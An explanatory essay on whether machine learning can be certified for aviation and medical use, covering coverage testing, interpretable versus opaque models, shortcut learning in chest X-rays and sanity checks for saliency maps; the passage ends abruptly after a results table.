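# Explainability and learning-process guarantees as objections to AI in healthcare and avionics

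## How safety-critical systems are assured and what machine learning changes

In machine learning, engineers supply examples of the behaviour they want, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the software reproduces that behaviour. Developers in medicine and aviation want to use it because it does well on problems that nobody knows how to solve by writing rules, such as recognising an object in a photograph. Two objections to using it where a failure can kill are that people cannot tell how a trained model reaches its output and that nobody can show its training was adequate.

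Many of the systems at issue are cyber-physical, meaning that their software senses and acts on the physical world. An autopilot reads airspeed and altitude and moves the control surfaces, and an automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and delivers insulin. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* calls a system safety-critical if its failure could cause death, serious damage to property or harm to the environment. Much medical software only advises a clinician, but the same objections apply to it because a wrong reading of a scan can also hurt a patient.

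### One braking requirement, from hazard to test

In civil aviation, safety work starts before engineers settle on a design. They list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed or misbehaved. The industry's teaching example, SAE International's *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example*, traces the function "Decelerate Aircraft On Ground" down to the braking system of an imaginary aircraft.

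Many airliners, for example, have automatic brakes, which apply pressure after touchdown without the pilot pressing the pedals, and an antiskid system, which releases pressure when a wheel starts to lock. If the automatic brakes keep applying pressure to a locked wheel, the tyre may burst and the aircraft may leave the runway. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule therefore requires antiskid to have priority over automatic braking at all times.

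To build this in, a supplier's engineers first turn the rule into a specification, a statement precise enough to test against: when a wheel is locking, the controller sends no automatic pressure to that wheel's brake. In the general form Goodloe gives, ψ stands for the conditions before the program runs and φ for what must hold afterwards. The program is correct if, whenever it starts with ψ true, it finishes with φ true. Here ψ is "automatic brakes armed, wheel locking" and φ is "automatic pressure on this wheel is zero". Specifying φ also defines what counts as wrong behaviour.

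A programmer then writes a line of code that applies automatic pressure if the automatic brakes are armed and the wheel is not locking. The team records a link from that line to the specification, and from the specification to the rule and the hazard. Under this practice, called traceability, every requirement must have code that fulfils it, and every piece of code must have a requirement that justifies it.

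Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. According to the FAA, structural coverage measures how complete the requirements-based tests are and supports the claim that the software contains no unintended function. A line that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

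Coverage comes in grades. Statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once, and decision coverage that every decision has come out both true and false, in the definitions of LDRA, a maker of testing tools. For the most critical software the airborne software standard, DO-178C, adds modified condition/decision coverage. Rapita Systems, another toolmaker, defines this as showing in addition that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. The braking line needs one more test at each grade:

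| Automatic brakes armed | Wheel locking | Automatic pressure | Grade that forces the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | applied | statement coverage |
| no | no | none | decision coverage |
| yes | yes | none | modified condition/decision coverage |

Of the three grades, only the strictest requires the tester to lock a wheel, which is the case the rule is about.

### Assurance levels and the one-in-a-billion target

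How much of this work a component needs depends on how serious the consequences of its failure would be. *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) describes how engineers grade each function from A, where failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. They then grade each item of hardware and software, allowing for backups in the design. These grades, called design assurance levels, determine how rigorously the developers must specify, review and test.

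The letter levels are paired with numerical limits on how often failures may occur. The best-known limit, for failures that could cause a fatal accident, is once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft systems together should cause less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, and a large aircraft has perhaps 100 such failure conditions, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The usual limits are 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures (level B) and 10⁻⁵ for major ones (level C), while minor failures (level D) may happen more often still. The FAA's guidance on these assessments, *AC 25.1309-1B*, treats the figure as an average, calculated by dividing the expected number of failures over the life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The FAA introduced such numbers in 1982 to supplement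 engineering judgement, not to replace it.

Nobody can measure such a failure rate for software, because a billion hours is more than 110,000 years and no program can be tested for that long. As Redman and colleagues point out, safety assessors treat software purely qualitatively, assuming that a development process of the right level leaves no design error serious enough to matter. Aviation therefore already trusts a process instead of a measured failure rate, but machine learning raises doubt about whether training can be a process of that kind.

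Medical devices are assured differently, with no equivalent of the billion-hour target. The maker of an insulin pump, for example, lists the ways the pump could hurt someone, such as an overdose during sleep, and estimates how severe and how likely each harm is. The maker then reduces the risks through design and argues that the benefit to patients outweighs the risk that remains. Regulators expect more clinical evidence for riskier devices, and they require the maker to keep collecting reports of faults and injuries after release.

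### How supervised training works

Aviation has chosen to begin with supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. For example, a camera system might have to report whether a vehicle is standing on the runway ahead. Engineers collect images, and people label each one "vehicle" or "clear". *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) writes the training set as S = {xᵢ, uᵢ}, where xᵢ is an image and uᵢ is its label. The aim is to find parameters θ that bring the function h_θ as close as possible to the true relation between images and labels.

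In a neural network, h_θ consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers a₁ to aₙ from the previous layer by weights w₁ to wₙ and passes the sum w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The weights make up most of θ. Engineers choose the number of layers and similar settings before training, and the weights start from arbitrary values.

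During training, the network produces an answer for each image, and a loss function measures how far that answer is from the label. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The computer repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times. Engineers hold back some images, using one portion to choose between candidate networks and another for a final test on images the network has never processed. They call good performance on new inputs generalisation, and the camera needs this because no real runway will match the training photographs exactly.

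After training, engineers can permanently fix the model's weights. The frozen model then computes its outputs by ordinary arithmetic. Delseny and colleagues call machine learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, which is a fair description of training but a misleading one of the frozen model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, rightly insist that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The same image gives the same answer every time, but nobody knows in advance what the answer will be for an image that hasn't been tried.

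A model can also keep learning in service, which the industry has firmly resisted. Redman and colleagues expected the first uses in commercial aviation to be frozen models only. A model that changes itself is no longer under configuration control (the record of exactly which version is flying), can learn the wrong things, and may stop behaving as pilots were trained to expect. They advised developers to collect data in service, retrain on the ground and certify the new version before it flies. The FAA likewise distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Engineers may instead use machine learning only as a design aid, for example to tune the settings of a conventional flight controller. This causes little difficulty, because no learned component flies and they can verify the controller with established methods.

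### What breaks

The aviation industry examined the problem early. *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) came out of a project at the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research consortium based at Texas A&M whose members include Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. SAE International, a standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE then wrote *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" meant to establish whether existing standards fit the way people develop machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its concerns: specifications consist of data, training sets have gaps, unintended behaviour is hard to find with the usual methods, designers and users cannot interpret the outputs, and a component whose behaviour is known only statistically is awkward to combine with conventional ones. Both groups concluded that the traditional methods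 are not enough by themselves, though Redman and colleagues would keep them as necessary. These are expert judgements rather than experimental results, but the main points are easy to check against the brake example.

For the brake controller, φ can be stated in a sentence, but for the runway camera it would have to define which arrangements of pixels count as a vehicle, in any weather and from any angle, and nobody can write that down. Goodloe asks what a specification of a hummingbird would be, even for someone who has gigabytes of pictures. The labelled images have to serve as the specification instead, and Redman and colleagues judged that at the current state of practice a training set "is not an adequate substitute for a specification". It may be incomplete, and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the system will receive.

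This loss does not affect every application. Engineers knew how to build collision-avoidance systems long before neural networks, as Goodloe notes, so they can state what a learned version must do and test whether it does. The difficulty is worst in perception, where machine learning also has the most to offer.

Neural networks also lack traceability, because no weight can be traced to a requirement in the way the line of brake code could. Engineers can print out every weight, but the printout does not show what the network is for. The closest equivalent to removing unjustified code is pruning, which deletes the weights and nodes that contribute least to the output. Redman and colleagues report that developers can often prune more than 90 per cent of a network with minimal effect on its performance. This saves memory, but it also shows how little anyone could have said about the purpose of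 the deleted part.

Structural coverage fares worst because it still yields a number, but one that shows little about how thoroughly a network has been tested. The code that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions with very little branching, and every input passes through every node. A single test case can therefore give 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A camera tested on one photograph would score the same as one tested on a million. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of nodes that a set of tests activates, but Goodloe considers such a target easy to reach and not very meaningful.

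Machine learning also complicates redundancy at the level of the whole aircraft. Designers guard against hardware faults by running the same function on several independent computers, which can use identical software as long as the development process has already dealt with design errors. But three copies of one neural network all have the same flaws, so they can fail on the same input. Redman and colleagues saw no clear way to ensure that separately trained networks, voting on the output, would be independent enough to solve this problem.

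### Two objections, often confused

The phrase "black box" often covers both objections, though they call for different evidence. The explainability objection concerns the finished model, because a person can read all its parameters and still not know why it gave a particular output for a particular patient or runway. The learning-process objection concerns how the model was trained, which can leave errors that being able to read the model does not remove. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three such errors. Approximation error occurs when the chosen family of functions contains nothing close enough to the truth. Estimation error occurs when the training set, which is only a sample, points to the wrong member of that family. Optimisation error occurs when the optimiser stops before it finds the best fit to the sample.

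How easily people can understand a model is separate from how well it was trained or tested. If a hospital fits a five-item risk score to the records of adults and then uses it on children, any doctor can follow the sum, but the score may still be badly wrong because it was trained on the wrong patients. In an aircraft, a neural network might replace a conventional fuel-management program because it needs less computing power. Nobody can say what the network's weights mean, but engineers can compare its outputs with the old program's on as many cases as they like.

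Delseny and colleagues list explainability and data quality as separate properties that a certifiable system should have. Goodloe accepts that explanations can help accident investigators and developers, but he doubts that they contribute much to assurance. He prefers trustworthy systems to ones that users merely trust.

The two objections overlap in one respect, because inspecting a model can reveal bad training. Redman and colleagues give the example of a military classifier that scored well at telling enemy tanks from friendly ones. It then emerged that the enemy tanks had been photographed on overcast days and the friendly ones on sunny days. The story is doubtful, since their own footnote points to an essay that calls it an urban legend, but models can learn to rely on such incidental differences in their training data.

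Supporters and opponents of machine learning in these systems have proposed five main approaches. Some would permit only models simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Others would judge a model by its measured results rather than its inner workings. European aviation regulators ask developers for learning assurance, a planned effort to find and correct errors in the learning process. The FAA prefers to examine each finished system on its own evidence. Some engineers try to prove mathematically what a trained network will do, or add a simpler monitor that can take over when the network departs from acceptable behavior.

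## The case for using only models people can inspect

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument for inspectable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Models that a person can follow in full are called interpretable, and the rest are called opaque models or black boxes. Rudin also counts models that companies keep secret as black boxes.

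Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. The model's seller would have to make sure no such alternative existed. Under a weaker version, the seller could still offer the opaque model but would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She accepts that some applications might need an opaque model, though she had not met one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require one.

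### Why Rudin rejects after-the-fact explanations

Many developers keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of its output that a second method produces afterwards. Rudin's main objection is that an explanation that matched the model for every possible patient would itself be a complete, understandable model, so the hospital could use it and discard the original. An explanation that does not always match is wrong for some patients. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it misleads the doctor in one case out of ten, and the doctor cannot tell which.

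An explanation may reproduce every output of a model and still describe the wrong calculation. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model can approximate the scores by using race even if COMPAS doesn't. Explanations can also leave out how a model uses its input. A heatmap over a photograph of a husky marks the regions that affected the network's output, but not what the network did with them. Rudin shows that the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can be nearly the same.

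The logical argument is sound, but it proves less than Rudin concludes from it. Any explanation simpler than its model must be inexact somewhere, but this does not show how often it is wrong or whether the errors matter. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, reply that every technology has failure modes and that people can still use one if they know what these are. That is a fair answer for a developer looking for patterns across thousands of cases, but it helps a doctor much less, because an explanation that matches the model well on average may still be wrong for a particular patient.

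Rudin also raises practical problems with COMPAS, which requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake. The score also leaves out how serious the current crime is, and judges may not know that they have to allow for it themselves. A model that showed how the score was added up would let them see that this factor was missing.

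### Whether simple models are less accurate

These arguments would not persuade a hospital if interpretable models missed many more sick patients. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are informative in themselves, such as age or blood pressure. She reports that, on records from Broward County, Florida, three rules do about as well as COMPAS at predicting arrest within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms her team compared differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

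Rudin's theory is that such results occur because many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well. She calls the models within a chosen margin of the best the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This is a reason to look for a simple model that fits well, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset.

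Finding the simple model can be hard. The program that produced the three rules, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list could take a laptop until the end of the universe, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most lists without checking them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Rudin thinks money is a bigger obstacle than computation, because it is hard to charge for a three-line model that anyone can copy.

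### How an additive model calculates a risk

For decades, doctors have used scoring systems, a kind of interpretable model in which they add a few whole-number points and look up the total in a table. Doctors devised hundreds of these by hand, but a computer can also choose the items and points from data. Rudin describes a scoring system, again for reoffending, that gives one point each for at least two earlier arrests, an age of 18 to 24, and an earlier arrest under a local ordinance, and subtracts one for an age of 40 or over. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a 73.1 per cent risk of arrest within three years.

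A generalised additive model works in the same way but replaces the points with curves. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), used one to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die. If p is the probability of death, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for pairs of features.

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age, and each f is a curve a doctor can see on a graph. A positive value of f raises the risk and a negative value lowers it. The constant β₀ is the starting point for an average patient. About a tenth of the patients died, which makes β₀ about −2.20. The table uses values Caruana and colleagues report for age and fever, and assumes every other term is zero.

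| | Patient aged 45 | Patient aged 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | −0.27 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Total, s | −1.47 | −0.85 |
| Risk of death, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) | 19% | 30% |

A doctor who disagrees with the 30 per cent can see exactly which line to dispute.

### The model that learned asthma was protective

The pneumonia data came from a US project in the mid-1990s to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

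The researchers also tried a program that learns readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics tend to seek help sooner. But the researchers wanted to use the predictions to decide who would get hospital care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

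Ordinary testing cannot catch this fault. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model scores better for having learned the pattern. He considers such a model good enough for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under current care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

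The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use with patients. Caruana and colleagues say that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern too, although they infer this from the rules rather than demonstrate it. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but the team could fix it by changing one number.

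Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 of the same patients and tested it on another 4,352. The terms for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were all negative. The asthma result was expected, but the earlier project had not recognised the other two as suspicious. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, and the researchers found that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because normal values had been entered as zero.

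To repair the model, an expert sets the asthma term to zero or redraws it above zero. Suppose the 86-year-old in the table has asthma and the model's term for it is −0.3 (an invented figure), which lowers the predicted risk from 30 to 24 per cent. Setting the term to zero brings the risk back to 30 per cent, and changing it to +0.3 raises it to 37. The expert cannot tell from the data which correction is right, because few of the asthmatics went without intensive treatment, so correcting the fault that inspection revealed depends on medical judgement.

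The interpretable additive model lost no accuracy on this task. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for LogitBoost, the better of the two opaque methods tested. The original neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so they were roughly level with the additive model. Caruana and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 195,901 patients for training and 3,956 features. The additive model and LogitBoost both had AUCs within 0.001 of 0.783.

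But that second model had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues explained its predictions for three patients by showing the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. Every term is readable, but no doctor will read all of them, so a model this size is only partly interpretable in the strict sense.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The asthma rule relied on a fact about the patient, but networks trained on images can rely on incidental details, like the weather in the tank story. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied it in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2 per cent from the National Institutes of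 Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent from Indiana University's network.

A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. When tested on each hospital's images separately, it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined score was higher than either because the network could gain a lot by identifying which hospital an image came from. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

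A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from these two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, though. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

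They then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was causing the problem by assembling five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, and only the division of cases between the two systems varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
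| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network performed better on images from the hospitals where it was trained and worse on images from elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 positive images, so its figures are rough, but the gap was statistically significant in all four unbalanced groups and absent in the balanced one. Training at a single hospital does not fully solve the problem, because scanners can differ between departments. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different makers, and a network could tell the two departments apart every time.

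The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Developers had few images of the new disease, and an image's source often indicated its label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined the kind of model that other groups had reported as accurate. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built one typical of dozens of studies and varied it slightly to produce hundreds more. The models appeared accurate but failed on images from new hospitals. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) that this kind of data let a system recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut.

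These studies support Rudin's distrust of opaque models, and she cites Zech and colleagues. They also weaken her case against explanations, because DeGrave and colleagues used post-hoc explanation methods to trace the shortcuts. Rudin concedes in passing that even an explainable model would have exposed the problem Zech and colleagues found. An explanation too unreliable for a decision about one patient can still help a researcher check thousands of images for something suspicious.

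### Images and other raw data

The main reply to Rudin is that some tasks have no adequate interpretable model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes this claim about many real-world problems, and cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, opaque or not. This conflicts only partly with Rudin's proposal, since she would ban an opaque model only where an interpretable one does equally well. The two sides mainly disagree about how often interpretable models do equally well, which depends heavily on the kind of data.

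Each entry in a patient record has a meaning, but Cinà and colleagues point out that a single pixel does not. Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, so an additive model of one image would need 50,176 curves, each for the brightness of one point. No curve would represent pneumonia, and the curves would all be wrong if the patient stood slightly to the left. Images from a runway camera pose the same problem. Delseny and colleagues list linear models as easy to interpret but poor on complex or high-dimensional problems, and neural networks as effective on such problems. The network that Zech and colleagues used had almost seven million parameters.

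The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues received chest X-rays only as table entries for findings such as "lung collapse" or "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). This design is sensible if a radiologist is available to read the image, but it leaves that reading, the hardest part of the task, outside the interpretable model.

Rudin's answer is the prototype network, which her collaborators Chen, Li and colleagues developed by adding a layer to the end of an ordinary image network. During training, this layer selects parts of the training images as typical of each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network compares a new photograph with these prototypes, scores each match for similarity, and chooses the class with the highest weighted total. A user can see which part of the bird resembled which prototype and how much each match counted, using the same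 numbers the network used to choose the class. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from, though harder to train.

There are good reasons to doubt that this solves the problem. The final sum is easy to follow, but the similarity scores come from the layers underneath, which are as opaque as before. Cinà and colleagues say that we may recognise a kidney in a highlighted region without knowing whether the machine recognises the same thing, and the same objection applies to a pair of matching patches. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that the contrast and sharpness of a chest X-ray can act as shortcuts. Two patches of lung could therefore match because similar X-ray machines took the images, while the radiologist sees two similar shadows. A radiologist would easily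 spot a prototype that showed a metal token, but one that matched on sharpness would look like sound medical reasoning. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, note more generally that a model may not use the features a person would, so inspecting it would not be enough to understand it.

Whether a prototype network counts as interpretable depends on the definition. It fails the strict test because nobody can follow the whole calculation, but it passes under Rudin's preferred approach of letting each field set its own standard. *No silver bullet* objects that interpretability has no rigorous definition and is unlikely to get one that everybody accepts. This complicates her proposed ban, since a regulator would have to decide which models qualify as interpretable before it could prohibit the others.

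The accuracy figures are also old. The comparisons on patient records date from 2015, and Rudin's claim about prototype networks rests on her collaborators' work from the late 2010s, which used birds as the example. The strong results on tables of patient data are a good reason to ask developers to try an interpretable model there first. The bird results are much weaker evidence about medical scans, and they cannot show how a prototype network would compare with the image models of 2026. Rudin's weaker proposal would help, because it would require every company selling an opaque scan reader to publish an up-to-date comparison.

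## The case for judging models by results rather than explanations

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine should choose systems by how well they perform in rigorous tests, whether or not anyone can explain them. London says that when an opaque model is more accurate than every interpretable model, a hospital that chooses an interpretable one accepts more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests in exchange for being able to follow the calculation.

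### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

People often trust experts because they can give reasons. A structural engineer can say why a beam must be a certain thickness, because engineers know the loads and materials well enough to calculate what will happen. London argues that medicine rarely has this kind of knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

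Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these participants developed lung cancer and died more often than the control group. London adds that doctors' own judgement is partly opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say which past cases led to that choice.

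London would restrict each system to the tasks it has been validated for, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would test the system on data from varied settings, look for circumstances in which it fails, and compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

He applies the same rule to the pneumonia model that learned that asthma was protective. Like Caruana, he considers the model accurate about who would die under ordinary care, but he would restrict it to that prediction rather than insist on interpretable models. This understates the value of finding the fault by reading the model, since a trial could have revealed it only by sending some asthmatics home on the model's advice.

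### How heatmaps and attribution scores are computed

London doubts that medicine needs explanations. In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that the available explanations do not do what doctors want, because they give false reassurance about individual patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on healthcare, also warns that explanations may cause more mistakes, according to the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes*. She would use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports.

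A heatmap marks where in an image a network responded, but not what it responded to, as Rudin's husky example showed. If a heatmap highlights the lower left lung, a radiologist may infer that the network detected fluid there, but the heatmap doesn't show that.

The simplest heatmap, or saliency map, uses the same kind of calculation as training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as

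E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

where x is the image and S is the network's score for one class, such as pneumonia. For each pixel, this gradient measures how fast the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. If an increase of 0.01 in brightness raises the score by 0.002, the pixel's value is 0.2. The software then colours the pixels with the largest values.

A gradient can miss something important if the score has already levelled off. Suppose S rises in step with a feature x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole score. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the real input:

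IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives 1, the score the feature produced.

Grad-CAM, a common method for X-rays, works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. This layer holds coarse grids, each recording how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average effect on the class score, adds the grids together, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that when a network ends by averaging these grids, the underlying map is just the class score spread out over positions, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the score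 is right.

For a table of patient data, developers more often use a feature-attribution score such as SHAP, which gives each input a share of the prediction. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) describes the features as players in a cooperative game and the prediction as what they win together. For example, a model might give an average patient a 10 per cent risk of sepsis. Fever alone raises this to 20 per cent, low blood pressure alone to 30, and both together to 60. The amount each feature adds depends on which is counted first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders.

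| Order | Added by fever | Added by low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 10 points | 40 points |
| Low blood pressure first | 30 points | 20 points |
| Average | 20 points | 30 points |

The averages add up to the 50 points that separate this patient from the average one. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations to evaluate, so software usually estimates the shares. Someone also has to decide what to give the model when a feature is "missing". If the software fills the gap with values from other patients, it can create combinations that never occur in real people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists correlated features as a known cause of failure in such scores.

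### Heatmaps that survived the loss of the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a separate test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

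Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which produces crisper pictures by discarding negative values when calculating gradients, hardly changed even when the network retained nothing it had learned. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the shape of a bird was still visible, but the pattern of positive and negative values was gone. A viewer could easily have mistaken the picture for an explanation of a working model.

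Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned how much a failed test proves. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps that highlight it. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, an espresso and a baboon appear side by side, and the network is trained to classify only the espresso. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. They agree that a useful explanation must depend on the model, but they suspect that the test is too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

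*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies the more basic problem that random noise scores very well on these checks, because two noisy maps never resemble each other, even though noise explains nothing. A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when only the upper layers change, since whatever the lower layers filter out stays irrelevant. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method marked as important, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients did.

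The randomisation tests therefore cannot rank methods, but they show that a sensible-looking heatmap is poor evidence of how a model works. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still recommends reporting one such test, along with measures of faithfulness and stability. Results also vary with the type of model. In *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), every medical vision-language model tested, meaning one that can process both images and text, failed at least one of three heatmap checks, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three.

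A map can pass these tests and still give no warning of a mistake. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH and tested each on 303,768 decisions about X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the flagged findings were false alarms, depending on the network and site. The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct flags from false ones. They compared it with a simpler signal, how far the network's score was above the threshold for raising a flag. The table gives the AUCs for one of the networks, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

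| Test site | Heatmap concentration | Distance above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

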